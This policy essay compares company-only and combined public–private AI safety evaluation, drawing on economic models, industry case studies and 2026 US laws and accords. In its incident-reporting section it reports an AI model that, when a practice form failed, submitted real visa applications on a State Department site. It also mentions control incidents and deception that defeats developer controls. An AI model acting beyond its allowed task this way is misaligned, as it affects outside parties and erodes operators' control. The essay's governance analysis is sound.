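The opposite result is also possible. In Lyon and Maxwell's *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (2000), companies first decide whether to adopt cleaner technology, and the regulator can then propose a pollution tax. The more the tax would cost the industry, the less likely it is to pass, which is a simple way to represent lobbying. If it fails, the regulator can offer companies a subsidy to cut pollution voluntarily. According to Fleckinger and Glachant, the 2003 version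 of the paper finds that companies' unilateral effort raises welfare. The agreement comes after the tax has failed, so unilateral effort cannot weaken the agreement by reducing the threat of a law.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* offers some evidence that voluntary programmes can weaken demand for a law. In its experiments, modest environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. Joint commitments by AI companies might therefore do more to discourage legislation than any one company's framework.

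An industry can also set up its own body to police its members. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models such a body in finance, which investigates members who may have cheated customers. Because the body serves its members, it investigates less often than customers would like. The threat of government enforcement makes it investigate more, but only just enough to keep the government from stepping in. In this model, the government can therefore protect the public without doing any investigations itself.

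*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* reports a laboratory experiment that supported these predictions. In the experiment, government oversight could largely offset the industry's power even when the government investigated less efficiently than the industry did. An understaffed testing body might therefore still improve companies' own testing if companies believed it would act. If lobbying had made it clear that the body would not act, companies would have no reason to test more than they wanted to.

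de Bettignies and Robinson combine lobbying with good behaviour. In their model, companies sometimes lobby for bad rules and then profit from being "good citizens" in spite of them. Socially responsible conduct can then raise or lower welfare, depending on how costly it is to capture politicians. An AI company could do something similar by helping to defeat a testing requirement and then advertising its own voluntary tests.

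### Paying regulators to look for problems

None of the models of voluntary effort is about AI. More recent models of AI regulation account more fully for whether regulators have a reason to do their jobs.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines a regulatory market, a combined regime in which the government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire private regulators to check whether the companies meet those targets. Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good tests. AI companies can see that choice before they decide how safe to be.

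Paying a private regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches fails because the regulator earns nothing for deterrence. Suppose good tests cost 1, catch 80% of unsafe companies and earn a bounty of 3 for each catch. While companies are unsafe, a regulator with good tests expects to earn 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4. But if companies see the good tests and become safe, the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. It then stops investing in good tests, and companies become unsafe again.

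Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays private regulators unless it discovers that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 3, a regulator that invests in good tests and deters unsafe behaviour earns 2. One that doesn't invest saves the cost of testing but may lose the payment.

Vigilant incentives work only if the government can find those failures. In this example, it has to discover more than a third of them, or the lazy regulator will earn more than 2. If industry persuaded the government not to look, the government would be paying for false assurance. Even with an honest government, the market can slow down companies whose work carries little risk. But Bova and colleagues find that the market balances safety and unnecessary delay better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain.

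*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that adds journalists and other commentators. Regulators in this model are self-interested. They benefit when people adopt AI, perhaps because taxes on AI products fund them, and effective regulation costs them money.

The regulator's payoff depends on whom the commentators investigate. If they reliably report which developers are safe, users can avoid unsafe products without the regulator's help. The regulator then gets the same benefit whether or not it does its job, so it saves money by doing nothing. If commentators investigate the regulator instead, users stay away when it isn't doing its job. The regulator then has a reason to do it, if the benefit of adoption exceeds the cost of regulating well. By this logic, reporters who ask what a public tester has done may improve its work more than reporters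 who only review AI products. Balabanova and colleagues conclude that commentators need incentives too, because good investigations are expensive.

*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI company produces true or false information. Accuracy costs the company money, but false information damages its reputation. A regulator can also reward accuracy and punish falsehood. The paper finds that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can effectively curb misinformation.

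Suppose accuracy costs the company 4. The market makes accuracy worth 3 to the company, with 2 from revenue and 1 from avoided damage to its reputation. Government rewards and penalties add another 2. Together they exceed the cost, but neither does so alone. If people trusted the regulator so much that they stopped blaming the company for false information, the total would fall to 4 and the company would no longer gain by being accurate. Li and colleagues do not model this effect, but their formula shows that a rule that rewards accuracy can still fail if it removes too much of the pressure from customers.

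### The model nobody has published

No published formal model appears to compare company-only evaluation with a combined regime when companies can lobby over the rules. The closest models each cover only part of the problem. Fleckinger and Glachant model lobbying and voluntary effort, but not testers who might miss a defect. Bova and colleagues model testers of different quality, but not lobbying of the government.

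The models disagree about whether public rules and voluntary effort help, and most of that disagreement comes from a few assumptions.

| Model | Main result | Change that could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | A weak floor on downstream companies lowers safety | The law also sets a floor for the upstream developer |
| Tsoy | Safety floors never lower total investment | Enforcement is imperfect and compliance shields companies from liability |
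| Fleckinger and Glachant | Voluntary effort lowers welfare when the regulator negotiates | The regulator can only seek a law |
| Lyon and Maxwell | Voluntary effort raises welfare | Negotiation comes before the law, without a subsidy |
| DeMarzo and colleagues | The threat of government enforcement improves self-regulation | Companies do not believe the threat |
| Bova and colleagues | Vigilant incentives produce good private regulators | The government rarely discovers what they missed |
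| Li and colleagues | Regulation and market pressure work together | Regulation weakens the market pressure |

A complete model would need to include a lobbied government that chooses the rule, companies that choose how much to test in response, and public and private testers who can both miss defects. It would still need a realistic figure for displacement. In the detection example, the combined regime does better if the company's detection rate falls from 60% to 55% and worse if it falls to 45%. We cannot tell from theory which is more likely.

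## What mixed inspection has done in other industries

Many other industries have had both public and private inspection for decades, so their records offer some evidence of how companies respond to it. The best evidence would come from an industry that governments inspected in some places and not at all in others, but such cases are rare because a government usually regulates a whole industry at once.

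| Case | Arrangement | What the evidence compares |
|---|---|---|
| Factory pollution in Gujarat, India | Private auditors do compulsory audits | Two ways of paying auditors |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Company employees do certification work for the regulator | Nothing; inquiries examined one failure |
| US chemical industry | A trade association's code without penalties | Members and non-members |
| US nuclear power | Industry inspectors with a public regulator behind them | Nothing; a case study of one industry |
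| US air pollution | Companies promise to police themselves | Heavier and lighter government surveillance |

None of these cases includes companies free of all public rules. The chemical industry comes closest, because only some companies joined the code, but federal pollution law applied to the others too.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an independent audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who measures pollution on three visits and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. On paper, an auditing firm can work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the Board can strike off an auditor who files a false report.

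Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system over two years with the Board's help. They took 473 factories and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a system with four changes:

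1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

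Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of readings were over the limit, while repeat checks found 59%. The true readings did not cluster below the limits, which ruled out the possibility that factories were cleaning up just enough to comply. It also ruled out the possibility that industry had persuaded officials to set limits that factories could barely meet, which would have been a form of regulatory capture.

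Under the old system, about 44% of the true readings across all pollutants were over the limit, but auditors reported that only about 16% were, or roughly one violation for every three that existed. Under the new system, they reported about six for every seven.

Many auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. The researchers introduced most of the four changes together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments had a separate effect.

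The changes also reinforce each other. If nobody repeats the measurements, a factory can bribe even a well-paid auditor. Repeat checks achieve less if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win their next contract. Random assignment removes that need, but it works only if the fixed fee covers the cost of a real audit. These links are a strong reason to combine central payment with random assignment rather than adopt either alone.

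Pollution at the factories in the new system fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of that difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The Board threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Better audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where factories expected a serious penalty.

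Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefit at $7,300. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually collude with auditors.

Factories in both groups had to be audited, so the trial does not show what they would have done without audits. Officials trusted the old audits so little that they barely reviewed them. The old system may have been slightly worse than no audits, since factories paid for reports that nobody used, but there is no evidence that it made them pollute more.

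### Boeing employees working for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft in the United States but lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need far more engineers to do all the work itself. But the employees' salaries and careers depend on the manufacturer.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly.

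Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

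In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

The FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed also did not know that Boeing had extended MCAS to operate at much lower speeds. Their report on training and U.S. airlines' manuals both omitted MCAS. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the officials about the software. A jury later acquitted one of those pilots of fraud.

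More information would not have solved every problem. The FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. After the first crash, the agency estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but it still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software.

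The inquiries do not show whether Boeing would have built a safer aircraft without the FAA. Airlines might have asked harder questions without a government certificate to rely on. But Boeing would have faced the same production pressure, and the inquiries' main findings do not suggest that it tested less because the FAA was involved. The FAA also grounded the aircraft for 20 months from March 2019, which a company-only regime could not have forced Boeing to accept.

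The investigators studied this aircraft because it had crashed, so their findings are a poor guide to how often delegated certification works. The FAA has used company employees to help certify aircraft for decades, and flying became much safer over that time. The arrangement did much worse than passengers had a right to expect, but that is weak evidence that they would have been safer without it.

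In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires aircraft manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over which of their employees can act on its behalf. The manufacturers' experts still do most of the work, but the law makes it harder to withhold a bad result from the agency.

### A chemical industry code without penalties

American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the main trade association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes called for companies to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much, and each company assessed its own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a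 "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) measured the effect on toxic emissions, using reports that federal law had required from factories since 1987. The data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies over ten years. The study weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same part of the industry.

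Dirtier companies were more likely to join the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points compared with the late 1980s, and members' by about 2.

King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike. After an accident, a company could also point to its membership as evidence that it had taken care. These are two of the ways a weak government rule might cause displacement, although here the false assurance came from the industry's own code.

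Members' slower improvement may have other explanations. They may have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Campaigners may also have put more pressure on companies outside the programme. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, members' slower relative improvement was no longer statistically significant. The study is better evidence that the code failed to speed up improvement than that the code slowed it down.

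Later research on voluntary pollution programmes is divided. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find them quite effective and others find them useless or harmful. They place *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) among the studies with the most negative findings. That study covered 3,278 chemical plants and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join.

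The same two researchers reached a more favourable conclusion about accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 plants and found that the programme improved safety. The difference makes sense, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its workers, while the harm from routine emissions falls mostly on other people. AI companies likewise have more reason to test for harms that would fall on themselves than for harms that would fall mostly on others.

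The programme made independent certification compulsory for members in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King argues in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on impartial compliance checks, and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

These studies compare companies that made a joint promise with companies that did not. Both groups were subject to federal law, so the studies cannot compare public regulation with none. On pollution, the promise appears to have added little to what companies would have done anyway, which is a reason for caution about joint safety commitments by AI companies.

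### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

The companies that run American nuclear power plants set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to King and Lenox, Joseph Rees concluded in a 1994 book that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

Unlike the chemical association, INPO could take its assessment of a plant to a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It did so twice, and the Commission carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the Commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO's inspectors could work cooperatively with operators most of the time because operators knew that INPO might report them to the Commission if they refused to improve.

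Nuclear operators also had unusual reasons to cooperate. They were few, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against every operator.

Rees's account does not prove that INPO made plants safer. The Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so the two bodies' effects are hard to separate, and no similar American plants operated outside INPO for comparison. But INPO's threats would have been much weaker without the Commission, so the mixed arrangement probably did better than INPO could have done alone.

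Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance.

They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of penalties. This is consistent with the account of INPO, because a regulator can watch a whole industry closely without threatening any particular company. A company that makes a promise only to escape an immediate penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed. For the same reason, safety promises that AI companies make during an investigation or a scandal may deserve less trust.

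Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation worked least well for the companies that most needed to improve.

Short and Toffel compare companies under stronger and weaker public oversight, though none without a regulator. Companies made more effort of their own where public oversight was heavier, the opposite of what we would expect if public oversight displaced private effort. If lobbyists persuade a government to inspect less, companies' own efforts may therefore decline too. The study was not a randomised trial, and inspectors may have paid more attention to facilities that differed in other ways.

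A government can also bargain away the pressure that makes self-regulation work. Toffel and Short cite an agreement in which the US Environmental Protection Agency protected livestock feedlots from enforcement if they joined a study of air emissions. The agency had reason to want better data, but such a deal removes a motive to cut emissions while the study lasts. An AI law that gave companies legal protection for joining a voluntary testing scheme would carry a similar risk.

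### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial suggests a way to pay for AI evaluations. Developers could pay into a central fund, and a public body could use it to hire evaluators, assign them to models and pay other testers to repeat some of the work. Developers would still pay for the evaluations but could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. The current EU code lets companies choose their evaluators, and the White House accord has them hire their own auditors, so both leave this conflict of interest in place.

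Random assignment would be harder in AI because there are few developers and evaluators. In the first year of the trial, 42 auditing firms worked for the factories. If only three organisations could evaluate a frontier model's biological capabilities, each would expect to evaluate the same developers again and might worry about offending them. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues say that assignments longer than a year may work better where getting to know a client is costly.

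Because there are few AI developers, a public body could afford to have someone repeat part of the testing for every major model instead of checking a random fifth. A regulator could also watch every leading company closely, and Short and Toffel found self-regulation most reliable under close watch. However, AI companies compete much harder than nuclear operators did, so an INPO for AI would have more trouble getting them to share information or accept delays. It would also need a regulator to turn to. The EU's AI Office has the powers for that role, but the American and British testing bodies do not.

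AI products change much faster than factories or aircraft, and an evaluation may be out of date within weeks if the developer updates the model, its tools or its safeguards. But a model is easier to recheck than a factory in one respect, because a factory's pollution varies from day to day, while a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and safeguards for a second evaluator to run the same test on. Any rule that requires repeat checks should therefore require developers to keep copies of what the first evaluator tested.

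The lack of an agreed measure of safety is a more serious obstacle. Auditors in Gujarat measured known pollutants by standard methods and compared them with legal limits, but AI evaluators disagree about what to measure. OpenAI and AISI reached opposite conclusions about whether GPT-6 Astra stays within its task. Paying evaluators to agree with a second tester could discourage them from trying new methods, and two evaluators might agree on a test that misses the real danger.

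Paying for accuracy would work better for results that a second tester can verify, such as the score on a fixed set of questions, the number of refusals or the number of successful jailbreaks from a given list. Evaluators looking for unknown dangers need a different reward, because a second team may miss a real defect that the first one found. A public body could pay them a fixed fee, plus a bonus for defects that other testers can reproduce once they know where to look.

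The same problem makes it hard to learn whether any AI testing regime works. King and Lenox could compare thousands of chemical plants because the law required them to report the same emissions in the same way. Researchers could not run a similar study of AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and no common record of defects. Common reporting rules would at least let researchers compare successive models from each company.

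The Boeing case is relevant to AI even without a common measure of safety, because an AI developer's staff, like Boeing's engineers, often know more about a product than the regulator does and work under pressure to release it. A developer could give a regulator hundreds of pages of satisfactory results and still leave out the one test with an alarming result. Regulators could ask for a list of every safety test the developer started, including those it abandoned or replaced, and give employees a protected way to report a missing result directly.

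## How public and private evaluation are being combined for AI

American lawmakers and officials have started to bring private AI evaluators under some public control. Illinois will make large developers pay for annual audits, and California will approve evaluators that companies may choose to hire. The White House has persuaded leading developers to commit voluntarily to outside audits. Few of these arrangements had begun by December 2026, so most of what can be learned about them so far comes from their written terms.

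### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI. Opposition had led California's legislators to drop a similar requirement from SB 53 ten months earlier, but it did not stop the Illinois law.

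The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other.

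These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat trial removed that reason by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund. The Illinois audit rules require neither, and they don't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same auditor.

The auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits help protect secrets, but an auditor without notes or copies may struggle to defend a finding that the developer disputes.

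The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself, and the auditor has no duty to test the model. The audit covers whether the developer has published a safety framework, followed it, reported on its models and told the truth about their risks. An auditor of OpenAI, for example, would check whether the company ran the tests its framework requires, but wouldn't have to check whether those tests were any good. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by asking for outside testing of the model.

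Auditing a company against its own promises gives it a reason to promise less. If its framework guarantees outside testers 20 days with each new model and the company gives them 10, the auditor may have to report a deviation, but if the framework guarantees only "adequate time", the auditor may have nothing to report. The Act requires frameworks to cover ten topics, including the use of outside testers, but sets no minimum for any of them. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which may deter some backsliding.

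The public will see a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. The developer makes the redactions, for reasons such as trade secrets or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those reasons allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy, and the Act lets the developer keep the redactions even when those offices ask for access. A developer could therefore hide an embarrassing passage from the officials best placed to judge whether it needed to be secret.

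A developer that passes an audit gains little beyond compliance and a better reputation, because the audit section offers no protection from lawsuits. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the Act and $3 million for later ones. Those are small sums for a company with revenue above $500 million, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

Despite these gaps, the audits will probably add more scrutiny than they displace. Brundage and colleagues placed the best current auditing at the lowest of their four levels, so there is little private auditing to displace.

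### California's register of auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private evaluators on 9 September 2026. From January 2029, one of them, AB 1405, bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law.

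AB 1405 doesn't require any company to have an audit, and SB 53 doesn't require frontier developers to have one. The register will therefore regulate auditors that these laws don't require frontier developers to hire.

Auditors may accept reasonable pay from the companies they audit, but may not review their own work. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for the subject matter at the company in the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the signed version bars individuals only from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit.

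AB 1405 requires the auditor to give its report to the company, but doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. That would help people judge a short or restricted audit, but outsiders may never see it. The public can report misconduct by auditors, but most people will have no way to spot it without the reports. An auditor's employees are more likely to know about misconduct, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it.

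Licensed accountants can follow their profession's well-established rules on independence and reporting instead of AB 1405's. But experience with financial controls doesn't by itself qualify someone to judge a test of an AI model's biological capabilities.

### Private evaluators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a regulatory market of the kind that Bova and colleagues modelled. This more ambitious arrangement would require AI companies to hire private regulators. The government would license and supervise these regulators instead of supervising the AI companies itself. Companies could choose their regulator, so regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods.

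In 2025 Dean Ball, an American AI policy writer, proposed a voluntary system in which government-approved private bodies would certify developers that met their standards. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. This gives companies a reason to join, but legal protection of this kind can also reduce voluntary testing.

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 1405, began much closer to Ball's proposal than it ended. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how its legal protection shrank:

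| Version | Effect in a lawsuit over injury or property damage |
|---|---|
| Early draft | Certification would be an affirmative defence, which could defeat the claim |
| Later draft | The court would presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise |
| Signed law | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The signed law therefore contains no legal shield. A company can show a court that it was audited, but the person suing can argue that the audit was superficial or missed the relevant danger.

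The signed law also dropped certification. In the early drafts, private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certification from those that fell short. An amendment also changed the definition of a covered audit, which had originally assessed whether a model met minimum requirements for safety or security. The final definition covers only a company's internal controls, as in AB 1405.

The law's remaining provisions set up a process for approving evaluators, called independent verification organisations. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for their expertise and independence. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so industry will help to shape the criteria. Including competitors makes it harder for one company to dominate,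 but all of them might prefer easy standards. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state, and the same may be true of these criteria.

State Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers do not have to hire an approved evaluator. A developer that hires one chooses it and pays it market rates, and the law gives the evaluator no right of access. Evaluators must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on changes to their funding, but they do not have to report what they found at any company.

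When California dropped the shield from SB 813, it removed the provision most likely to make companies less careful, but also their strongest reason to take part. The law may therefore have little effect unless insurers or large customers start to ask for evaluations. The remaining danger is that people may mistake the state's approval of an evaluator for approval of the models it has evaluated. The agency must publish a statement that it does not endorse any AI system, but few users are likely to read it.

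### When evaluators compete for clients

A developer that can choose its evaluator may prefer one that finds fewer defects. Suppose two evaluators each charge $1 million, and each defect they find costs the developer $500,000 to fix. If the strict evaluator would find 10 defects and the lenient one 4, hiring the strict one would cost the developer $6 million in total, compared with $3 million for the lenient one. The lenient evaluator would be cheaper even if the strict one charged nothing, because the developer would still spend $5 million on repairs.

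This example assumes that the missed defects cost the developer nothing, so it fits harms to other people better than defects that would annoy customers or lead to lawsuits.

In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman want governments to be able to take away an evaluator's licence for a misleading plan, lost independence or obsolete methods. The threat works only if the licence is valuable enough and the government is likely enough to notice a problem. If leniency would win an evaluator an extra contract worth $2 million in profit, and losing its licence would cost it $10 million in future profit, leniency is profitable unless the chance of losing the licence is above 20%. If losing the licence would cost $40 million, the threshold falls to 5%.

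In California, the state's approval of evaluators may matter little. Companies don't have to use approved evaluators, and an auditor that lost its approval could apparently keep selling covered audits as long as it stayed on the AB 1405 register. Any government might also hesitate to remove an evaluator if only two or three organisations could do the same work.

*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) proposes continuing checks on auditors to avoid "audit and process theater". It also proposes rotating the leadership of the bodies that set audit standards, so that no company can dominate them. These measures would help with low standards and poor auditing, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor that met the standards unless someone else chose the auditor.

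### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026), but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

A company that takes part chooses and pays its own auditor. Taking part earns it political goodwill and perhaps a better chance of avoiding a stricter law. Published accounts don't specify what the auditors will examine, how much access they will get or who will read their reports. A board committee could let safety staff bypass managers who want an early release, but directors answer to shareholders, not to the people a model might harm.

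Carvão and colleagues interviewed 49 technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff. Some of those from industry privately accepted that voluntary commitments could not prevent harmful uses of AI.

The companies took more than two months to agree on an end-of-December deadline for hiring their auditors. The first audits will therefore come in 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the accord adds little to what companies were already doing.

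### The Super Intelligence Force and incident reports

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October after meeting the companies' leaders, CBS News reported. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The force has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee AI, so its deadline is about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

At its first meeting, in mid-October, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Clayton told CNBC that the force had set out "a protocol and path" to ensure companies implement the accord, but he did not say what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

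By then the force already had an incident to deal with. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

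The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 17 October, Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that companies are responsible when their products hack websites. MeriTalk reported that the force was considering mandatory incident reports.

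The government's published guidance is still voluntary. On 16 October CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten practices for companies that train and test powerful AI agents. Several of those listed in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, such as strict limits on network access and tests of monitoring systems, address the failures of the summer. The agencies also advise companies to have independent auditors check their controls and to share information on incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA.

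The voluntary guidance covers many more incidents than Illinois's compulsory reporting does. The guidance defines a control incident as any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's limits. The visa applications would probably count. In Illinois, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model can be reportable without injury, but only if the model uses it to defeat its developer's controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face, one of the most serious AI incidents of 2026, might therefore not have been reportable in Illinois.

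A federal duty to report incidents like these would help the public more than a promise to hire auditors, because it would create a record of failures that independent researchers could study. But Clayton's force can only make recommendations. The 2026 elections gave Democrats control of Congress. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could attract very large majorities in both parties. Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a presidential veto, and he warns that sponsors might have to weaken a stronger bill to win that many votes.

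Who receives the reports also matters. The force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. The Pentagon has blacklisted Anthropic, so the company may worry about how officials will use an honest report. A law could reduce that worry by stating what the government can do with the information.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to host embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company and see its models over a longer period. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to this on 12 September 2026, and ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match it.

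An evaluator embedded in an AI company could solve some problems that outside testers have had, such as Apollo's lack of time with GPT-6 Astra. The evaluator could follow a model through training, notice when staff abandoned a test with an alarming result, and check whether monitors were working during dangerous evaluations.

The Boeing case shows that people who work inside a company may not pass on an alarming result. An AI evaluator who depends on a developer for office space, data and contract renewal may feel similar pressure to stay quiet. The pledges will be much more useful if evaluators can report a serious problem to a public body without the company's permission, and if the company can't end the arrangement as soon as they do. Reports of the pledges don't make clear whether either condition will apply, or who will choose and pay the evaluators.

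### How the designs compare

The table checks each arrangement for features that could leave the public worse off than company testing alone.

| Condition for harm | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard below current practice | Possible, because companies write their own frameworks | Sets no standard for models | Sets no standard for models; criteria for evaluators due by 2028 | Unclear |
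| Legal shield | None in the audit section | None | None; an audit can be evidence in court | None reported |
| Preemption | Blocks local rules in Illinois | None | None | None; a voluntary accord cannot override state law |
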